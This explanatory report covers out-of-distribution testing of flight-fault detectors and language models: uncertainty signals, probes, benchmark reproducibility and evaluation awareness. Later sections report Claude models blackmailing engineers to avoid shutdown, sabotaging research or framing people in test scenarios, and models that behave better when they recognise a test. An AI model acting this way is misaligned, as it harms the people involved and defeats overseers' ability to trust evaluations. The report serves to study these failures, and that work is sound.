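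Mittag and colleagues tested whether the detectors' signals change during a flight even without a fault, by scoring normal flights as if a fault had begun at step 166. On these flights, a detector that responds only to faults should have an AUROC of about 0.5. The Lyapunov detector, which measures how quickly similar flight paths move apart, scored 0.812. The density detector scored 0.376 because its signal tended to fall during normal flights, so comparing its signal before and after a real fault would understate its performance.

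Matched-time scoring removes this effect. It pairs each flight that has a fault with a normal flight that has the same random seed, and compares their signals at the same time steps after the fault began. In the example above, it compares 5 and 6 with 5 and 6, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. The Lyapunov detector's average AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.539, close to chance, while that of PEDM, the best detector, fell only from 0.935 to 0.874.

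PEDM learns to predict the lander's next state from its current state and the chosen action. Its signal is the gap between the actual next state and the closest of several predictions, so it can detect a movement that is abnormal for the chosen action even if it would be normal after another.

The benchmark defines FPR95 as OpenOOD does, with faulty steps in place of OOD images, so it measures false alarms on normal steps. Detection delay is the number of steps from the start of the fault to the first alarm. If there is no alarm, the delay is set to 334 steps, the length of the rest of the run. Both figures are averages over the nine faults.

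| Detector | What its signal measures | AUROC | FPR95 | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | Error in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 37.8% | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | Unusual patterns over recent steps | 0.839 | 38.4% | 49.2 |
| Density | How rare the current readings are | 0.730 | 60.9% | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Disagreement between several predictions | 0.720 | 64.2% | 131.6 |
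| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding the input | 0.705 | 66.8% | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the normal average | 0.649 | 74.3% | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov | How fast similar flight paths separate | 0.539 | 74.2% | 261.6 |
| CUSUM | Accumulated deviation from normal | 0.495 | 80.6% | 145.5 |

Matched-time scoring is also limited because a fault that changes the flight can put the faulty and normal landers in very different places within a few seconds. The density detector did best on the stuck engine, with an AUROC of 0.919, because the lander soon drifted into unusual positions. Detecting those positions is useful for raising an alarm, but the score doesn't show that the detector can identify an engine fault or notice one before the lander goes off course.

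### Three measures, three winners

For noisy, missing and shuffled readings and the sudden change in range, the best detector had an AUROC of at least 0.997 and raised an alarm within one step on average. The measures agreed less on the other faults. The table lists the best detector on each measure and its result.

| Fault | Highest AUROC | Lowest FPR95 | Shortest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed readings | PEDM, 0.697 | PEDM, 84.6% | Time-series features, 72.6 steps |
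| Stuck engine | Density, 0.919 | Density, 50.9% | Mahalanobis, 32.1 steps |
| Larger movements | PEDM, 0.927 | PEDM, 17.0% | Time-series features, 26.9 steps |
| Larger movements, main engine only | PEDM, 0.636 | Time-series features, 76.4% | CUSUM, 145.9 steps |
| Gradually larger movements | PEDM, 0.869 | PEDM, 48.7% | Time-series features, 81.3 steps |

A different detector came first on each of the three measures only when the fault depended on the main engine, and none of the three performed well. PEDM raised no alarm in any of the 20 runs. The time-series detector had an AUROC of 0.489 and CUSUM 0.470, both slightly below chance. The delay measure counts any alarm after the fault starts, even one that would have occurred anyway, so a detector that raised an alarm at every step would have a perfect delay of zero. CUSUM's alarms may therefore have had little to do with the fault.

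The disagreement over larger movements matters more in practice, because two detectors worked fairly well. PEDM had the higher AUROC, 0.927, but took 297.3 steps to raise an alarm. The time-series detector had an AUROC of 0.899 and took 26.9 steps. If each step lasted a tenth of a second, the time-series detector would raise its alarm about 27 seconds earlier.

PEDM is slow to raise an alarm partly because Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest signal in a held-out sample of normal flight. Most of the other detectors used a high percentile of normal signals, which is easier to exceed. The differences in delay therefore reflect the threshold rules as well as the signals. A developer choosing between PEDM and another detector should first set both thresholds to give the same number of false alarms per hour.

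The size of the fault also affects the result. When the movements were 2.2 times as large as normal, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.927 and an FPR95 of 17.0%. When they were 1.15 times as large, its AUROC was 0.608 and its FPR95 was 69.5%. A developer could therefore pass a badly written test by choosing a large enough fault.

An average delay can also hide missed faults. Suppose a detector flags 19 faults immediately and never flags the twentieth. If the missed fault is counted as a 334-step delay, the average is 334/20, or 16.7 steps. That looks better than the time-series detector's 26.9 steps, despite the missed fault. A pass rule should therefore limit the share of faults without a timely alarm, instead of the average delay.

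### Writing a pass rule for a moving system

The maximum delay depends on what has to happen after the alarm. Suppose a camera fault begins when an aircraft is one nautical mile from the runway and flying at 120 knots, so that it will arrive in 30 seconds. The pilot has to decide whether to abandon the landing by the half-mile point, 15 seconds later, and needs five seconds to respond to an alarm. The alarm must therefore come within ten seconds. A complete rule might look like this:

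| What the rule fixes | Example |
|---|---|
| Fault | Camera noise of a stated strength, starting one nautical mile from the runway |
| Maximum delay | 10 seconds |
| Detection rate | At least 95% of faults flagged in time, with later alarms counted as misses |
| False alarms | At most one in 10 hours of approaches, with consecutive flagged images counted as one alarm |
| Action | The display removes the runway guidance and the pilot abandons the landing |
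| Reset | The guidance stays off for the rest of the approach |

The rule should also exclude runs in which the alarm was already on when the fault began. Otherwise, a detector could get credit for a false alarm that happened to overlap with a real fault.

To show with 95% confidence that the monitor meets the detection limit, the tester would need 59 independent faults, all flagged in time. OOD-RL-Bench runs each fault 20 times, and flagging all 20 in time would show only that the detection rate is at least 86%. For the false alarm limit, the tester would need 30 hours without a false alarm, or 1,200 approaches at 90 seconds each.

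The test also has to include the response to an alarm. In OOD-RL-Bench, the detectors scored each flight after it had ended, so an alarm could not save the lander. A full test would let the alarm trigger the fallback and record whether the aircraft stayed safe. It would do this for false alarms too, because abandoning a good landing adds work for the crew and uses fuel.

Mittag and colleagues published the code, trained policy, settings and results for each fault in the lander experiment, so another laboratory can repeat it. They also want reports to state the number and length of runs, when the fault began, the random seeds, the software versions, and whether the fault occurred during the flight or was added to a recording.

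Testing is harder on real aircraft because nobody can fly exactly the same approach twice, once with a fault and once without. The tester can add camera noise to a recorded approach and compare the monitor's signals at matching times, as long as the camera system did not control the flight. If it did, or if the fault changes how the aircraft moves, the later images in the recording would not match the path the aircraft would have taken, so the tester has to make the comparison in a simulator.

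## Language models tested on unfamiliar situations

The researchers who tested runway monitors knew which runways the network had trained on, so they could test it on 79 others. Testers of a large language model rarely know its training data this well. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, by training on a vast collection of text. Its developer usually keeps that collection secret, so a tester who writes an unusual question can't be sure the model hasn't trained on something like it.

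### Substitutes for a known training set

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that training on web-scale text has blurred the boundary between in-distribution and OOD inputs. To get a clear boundary, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues trained their own small model on 650 million tokens of simple stories without typing errors (*At the Edge of Understanding*, 2026). Misspelled words are OOD for this model, though they would be ordinary for one trained on web forums. Testers of larger models have to use substitutes for a clear boundary, and four are common.

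Material dated after a model's training can be new to the model and still describe a familiar kind of situation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models would do things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The models had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the scenario, so they could not have read about it. But Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned from fiction about AI.

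Testers can also hold out a type of situation from fine-tuning, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. For example, they might fine-tune an assistant only on conversations, then test it on tasks where it sends emails on its own. The developer knows what the fine-tuning data contain, but the pretraining data may still include that type of situation.

Some tests change a question's spelling, phrasing or language without changing what it asks. Suresh and colleagues added typing errors to the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. With errors in 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano. Web text is full of typing errors, so these questions may not be strictly OOD. An error in a name or formula can also make a question harder for anyone, which would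 account for some of the drop.

The last substitute is distance from the fine-tuning data. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, cover a signal that compares the probability of a text under the fine-tuned model with its probability under the original one:

signal = ln p_original(x) − ln p_fine-tuned(x)

Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model on its customers' questions. A question about mortgages might have a log probability of −60 under the original model and −40 under the fine-tuned one. Subtracting the second from the first gives a signal of −20. A request for a poem might have −80 and −85, which gives 5. The original model provides a rough estimate of p(x | OOD), which an ordinary density model lacks. A high signal doesn't mean the answer will be bad, because the model may have learned about poems in pretraining.

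### Signals from a language model

The simplest uncertainty signal for a language model's answer is the average of −ln p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token. Without averaging, long answers would look less certain, because two tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.81, while twenty have 0.12. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out that token probabilities also mix uncertainty about meaning with variety in wording. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia may split its probability between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", which raises the signal even though both answers mean the same thing.

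Semantic entropy addresses this by measuring disagreement in meaning. The tester asks the question N times and groups the answers, usually putting two in the same group if each logically implies the other. If group k contains n_k answers, then

SE = −Σ_k (n_k / N) ln(n_k / N)

If a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and answers Canberra six times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once, the semantic entropy is 0.90. If it answers Sydney all ten times, the entropy is zero, even though the answer is wrong. Semantic entropy therefore has the same weakness as softmax-based signals for images, because it doesn't distinguish confident mistakes from confident correct answers.

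Other signals use the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output. Suresh and colleagues trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild these states from a small number of learned "concepts". Their novelty signal is

F = (rebuilding error / typical error) + Σ_i z_i ln((1 − p_i) / p_i)

Here z_i is how strongly concept i is active, and p_i is how often it was active in the autoencoder's training data. A concept with a strength of 1 adds 4.6 to the signal if it was active 1% of the time, and nothing if it was active half the time. The paper calls this an energy score, but it is unrelated to the energy signal for image classifiers. When every word in a story had a typing error, the small model's states activated nearly 30% more concepts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the number of active concepts rose as accuracy on MMLU fell. That comparison is between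 groups of questions, so it doesn't show how well the signal predicts which individual questions the model will get wrong.

A correctness probe is a small classifier that uses the model's hidden states to predict whether its answer is right. Unlike a distance measure, it needs examples labelled as right or wrong. The remaining signal, stated confidence, is the easiest to get because the tester just asks the model how sure it is.

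### When every sampled answer is wrong in the same way

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.752 and 0.884. A correctness probe scored between 0.750 and 0.888. The probe was better for Qwen, which often gave the same wrong answer every time, while semantic entropy was better for Llama and Ministral.

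They also tested whether a threshold set to limit errors would still do so on new questions. On a calibration set, they chose the highest threshold that kept the error rate among the model's given answers within a target. On new biomedical questions, Ministral's error rate was well above the strict targets when the threshold used only entropy, a problem that a good AUROC on general knowledge would not have revealed. Adding the probe brought the error rate closer to the targets.

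Semantic entropy did much worse with a stronger model. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on seven sets of questions. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers. The token signal combines uncertainty about individual tokens with how much confidence varies between sampled answers.

| Questions | Semantic entropy | Token signal |
|---|---|---|
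| Finance and law | 0.507 | 0.721 |
| Ambiguous questions (AmbigQA) | 0.623 | 0.630 |
| Synthetic financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.560 |
| Multi-step questions (HotpotQA) | 0.624 | 0.709 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 0.481 | 0.745 |
| Long regulatory filings | 0.620 | 0.685 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.812 |

Among questions answered wrongly, the share whose sampled answers all formed one group ranged from 39% on AmbigQA to 99% on the financial summaries. Semantic entropy is zero when all the answers form one group.

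The grouping is probably part of the problem. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their text embeddings, and two summaries that differ in one figure can have very similar embeddings. A version that uses the degree of similarity instead of fixed groups scored 0.750 on the summaries. The exact order of the methods is uncertain because each question set has only 30 to 200 examples, but a semantic entropy of zero is clearly weak evidence that an answer is right.

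### Probes and stated confidence on new material

Probes can learn shortcuts, such as measuring length when wrong answers in the training questions tend to be longer. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, avoided this by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to predict whether the added word was correct. They balanced the data so that neither the answer alone nor the added word alone gave any clue. They trained the probes only on TriviaQA, then tested them on HaluEval and PopQA. In each cell, the first AUROC is for the new method and the second is for an ordinary probe trained on right and wrong answers.

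| Model | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.759 / 0.769 | 0.745 / 0.654 | 0.653 / 0.541 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.687 / 0.752 | 0.710 / 0.694 | 0.678 / 0.642 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.732 / 0.615 | 0.678 / 0.607 | 0.573 / 0.585 |

For Gemma and Llama, the ordinary probe did better than the other probe on familiar questions and worse on new ones, as expected if it had learned a shortcut. The two probes also read the hidden states at different tokens, which could explain some of the difference. PopQA's questions are about obscure subjects, and the models often asked for clarification, which counted as a wrong answer. All three question sets are public and the language models may have seen all of them, so "OOD" here means new to the probe.

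Other studies found larger failures. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a Llama probe kept 81% of its advantage over a baseline of always guessing the more common class when it moved to new data sets. On average, the Qwen probe did slightly worse than this baseline and the Gemma probe did much worse, with two sharp drops when PopQA was the new data set. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on negated versions. Probes on some early layers had an AUROC near 0, meaning they consistently labelled true statements as false and vice versa, while probes on middle layers transferred well. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.95 within each type of data for Llama 3.3 70B, but a probe trained on one unusual kind of lying scored about 0.28 on the study's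 main types of true and false statements. Training on all the types together worked well for each of them, but testers can't include types that nobody has thought of.

Some instability in a detector's verdicts comes from random seeds rather than unfamiliar material. In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that judge whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. All the existing detectors lost at least 0.15 AUROC under distribution shift. But when a detector changed its verdict on equivalent texts, random seeds accounted for more than 80% of the disagreement, and averaging over four seeds removed much of it.

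Language models' stated confidence is unreliable before calibration training, which teaches a model to match its confidence to its accuracy. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), Llama 3 8B gave a confidence above 50% for 84.8% of its wrong answers on one set of questions and 92.2% on another. Calibration training cut these shares to 13.3% and 4.0%. The improvement doesn't always carry over to other subjects. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that a Qwen model calibrated on mathematics was well calibrated on other mathematics but not on factual questions.

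Translating a benchmark may be too mild a test of whether a model's confidence stays reliable in unfamiliar situations. Kale (2026) found in *Beyond Calibration* that the stated confidence of two leading models was about as reliable on benchmarks translated into Marathi, an Indian language, as on the English originals. It was much less reliable on questions about local Marathi facts, and the models' stated confidence stayed high after they had invented answers.

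### Training on cases like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* examines conduct rather than factual errors. It reports a performance test, so there is no detection signal or alarm threshold. Kutasov and colleagues measured the misalignment rate, the share of runs in which the model takes a harmful action that its developers trained it to avoid. They averaged this rate over three scenarios, called honeypots, which tempt the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Anthropic's shorter account of the work, *Teaching Claude why*, gives a blackmail rate of up to 96% for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.

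The researchers generated tens of thousands of new scenarios similar to the honeypots. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that avoided the harmful action. In a second version, they told the model to consider ethics and rules when it wrote the responses, then removed that instruction before training. These responses more often explained the model's values as well as declining the harmful action.

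They compared this with a data set called "difficult advice", in which the assistant gives careful advice to a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. The user faces the dilemma, and the assistant has no harmful action to take.

| Fine-tuning of Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of data | Misalignment rate on honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, harmful action avoided | 30 million tokens | 15% |
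| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last two models scored almost the same on the honeypots but differed on a separate automated audit, which covers a broader range of misconduct. Training on similar scenarios did not improve the audit results, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour.

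The advice worked partly because the researchers had Claude rewrite each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and not only because it was unlike the test. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution combined with stories about well-behaved AI systems, which were also unlike the honeypots, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

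#### What a pass on the honeypots would have certified

Kutasov and colleagues set no acceptance limit. If a buyer had required a misalignment rate of at most 5%, both models trained on ethical reasoning in similar scenarios would have passed. That result would have shown only that the models rarely take the harmful action in three scenarios that resemble their training data. According to the audit, they did not behave better elsewhere.

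More runs would not fix this, because even 3,000 runs with no harmful action would put a 95% upper bound of about 0.1% on the rate of harmful actions only for variants of the same three scenarios. The problem resembles the leakage auditors found when images from one video appeared in both the training and test sets. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

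A released model shows the same pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on honeypot-like scenarios, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two models also differ in other ways.

The researchers also used the honeypots to compare many versions of the training data, so even the advice model's 1% is probably slightly too low. The audit is better evidence, although Anthropic designed it and it also covers a finite list of failures. Another laboratory could imitate the method, since the report describes the steps for creating the advice and reproduces the instructions used for the honeypot responses. To repeat the experiment exactly, it would need Claude Sonnet 4 and the same data, and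 Kutasov and colleagues warn that results may differ with other models.

### Rankings that change with the settings

Even with the same model and the same questions, a result depends on how the tester asks and scores them. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, measured this on five benchmarks related to alignment. They tested three open models, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 1.5 9B, and varied four settings:

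- the prompt template, with four versions that included a plain question and an instruction to think step by step
- the decoding method, which was either always choosing the likeliest token or sampling at a temperature of 0.3 or 0.7
- the number of worked examples in the prompt, which was 0, 3 or 5
- the scoring rule, which either extracted an answer from the model's text or compared the probabilities of the possible answers

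Not every combination is possible, so most benchmarks had 48 set-ups. Li, Fan and Zhuang counted how many set-ups reversed the more common ranking of each pair of models. The third column shows the least stable pair. The last column shows the average rank correlation between two set-ups, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Benchmark | Subject | Set-ups that reversed a verdict | Orders of the three models, out of 6 | Rank correlation |
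|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 23 of 48 | 5 | 0.05 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 21 of 48 | 4 | 0.14 |
| ToxiGen | Implicit hate speech | 17 of 48 | 5 | 0.13 |
| XSTest | Unnecessary refusals | 14 of 48 | 6 | 0.16 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 3 of 12 | 3 | 0.63 |

A tester could therefore produce any ranking of the three models on XSTest by choosing the set-up. Five of the six rankings were still possible without the step-by-step template and the higher temperature, which are less standard for these benchmarks.

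The scores varied enough to change a pass into a fail. Qwen's score on BBQ ranged from 33.1% to 86.0%. With an acceptance limit of 70%, two set-ups chosen at random would give different verdicts about half the time. An OOD test that compares two scores could show a large performance drop just because the tester used a different template for each.

The choice of evaluation software also affects results. Li, Fan and Zhuang ran Qwen through three popular packages with the same nominal settings, and the results differed by 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. The packages scored different things under the same benchmark name. An early error in the team's own code also cut off the end of long prompts, which removed the test question.

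The study tested only small models, compressed to run on consumer hardware, and the gaps between stronger and weaker models may be more stable. Some set-ups may also have kept the test from working properly. All three models had the same lowest score, 50.5%, on both ToxiGen and XSTest, which could mean each gave the same answer to every question. But most of the instability remained when the researchers excluded set-ups in which the software often failed to extract an answer.

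### Settings that belong to a pass

A pass should apply only to the settings that the tester fixed and recorded. Setting the limit in advance, as the draft ISO/IEC rule requires, isn't enough if the developer can choose the template afterwards.

| What to record | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and numerical precision | Less compression changed scores by a median of 1.7 points, but by up to 20.7, in *SafetyRepro* |
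| System prompt and template | Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI another name |
| Temperature, number of samples and seeds | The sixth order on XSTest appeared only at a temperature of 0.7 |
| Worked examples and the limit on prompt length | Longer prompts pushed the question past the limit in *SafetyRepro*'s first version |
| Scoring rule, software package and its version | Three packages differed by about 22 points |
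| Layer, token and grouping rule, if the test uses a signal | Early-layer probes reversed their verdicts on negated statements |
| How closely the fine-tuning data resemble the test | Two Claude models tied on the honeypots but not on the audit |

*SafetyRepro* proposes a similar record that also lists the lowest and highest scores across the set-ups and everything the tester did not vary, such as content moderation and the version of the online service. It acknowledges that a developer could still manipulate the result by choosing which set-ups to include. A buyer could prevent this by specifying the set-ups and requiring a pass in every one. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) adds the type of fine-tuning and step-by-step reasoning to the factors that may affect how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

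### When the model recognises the test

Even a test that follows a complete record can be a poor guide to deployment if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. In its technical report on Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted in Willison (2025), Anthropic withheld the full results of a suite with blackmail, murder and framing scenarios. The model often said it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to represent real situations.

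These are also the only two released models that Anthropic trained on honeypot-like scenarios. A near-zero blackmail rate could therefore come from generally better conduct, training on similar cases or recognising the test, and the rate alone can't show which.

Models other than Claude also recognize tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple probe on the hidden states of six models, and in each one it separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. The probe may have partly detected differences in style, just as a correctness probe can detect length. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models put the probability that they were being evaluated at 15% to 55% even when their instructions described a real deployment. This suspicion was correct, since they were in an experiment. To know whether models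 can tell the difference, testers also need the false alarm rate, which is how often a model suspects a test when it is serving real users.

#### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The evidence is mixed on whether a model's written remarks about being tested affect its behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes experiments in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. Removing such remarks increased covert misbehaviour, and inserting them decreased it. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that these remarks had little effect on what reasoning models did. It also cites work that treats recognising a test and acting on that recognition as separate abilities. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*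 (2026), which ran eight experiments on 37 open models, likewise argues that a safety claim should specify which kind of awareness the tester measured.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Suppose a model recognises 80% of test runs, never misbehaves in those, and misbehaves in 10% of the others. Its measured misbehaviour rate is 2%, so it passes a test that allows up to 5%. In deployment, where it doesn't suspect a test, the rate is 10%. If it instead misbehaved in 10% of the runs it recognised and in none of the others, its measured rate would be 8% and it would fail the test, even though it would not misbehave in deployment.

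#### The test as an OOD input

If real use is the reference, a recognisable test is itself OOD. The inequality that auditors use for drift shows how much this matters. The difference between a model's misbehaviour rates in the test and in deployment can be as large as d, the total variation distance between the two sets of inputs. A probe's AUROC sets a minimum for d:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + d − d²/2

With an AUROC of 0.7, d is at least 0.23. The inequality therefore can't rule out a gap of 23 percentage points between test and deployment. The real gap may be much smaller, but the test result alone doesn't show that.

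Testers can make scenarios more realistic, replay real requests, or report results separately for runs in which the model mentions a test. The last method misses runs in which the model recognises a test without saying so. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also adjust its hidden states. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then used this method to make it behave during a test as it did with real users. They could check the result because they had trained in the behaviour themselves, but a tester of an ordinary model has no known behaviour to compare it with.

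*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. Under a three-way decision rule (pass, fail or inconclusive), the verdict would be "inconclusive", however low the measured misalignment rate.
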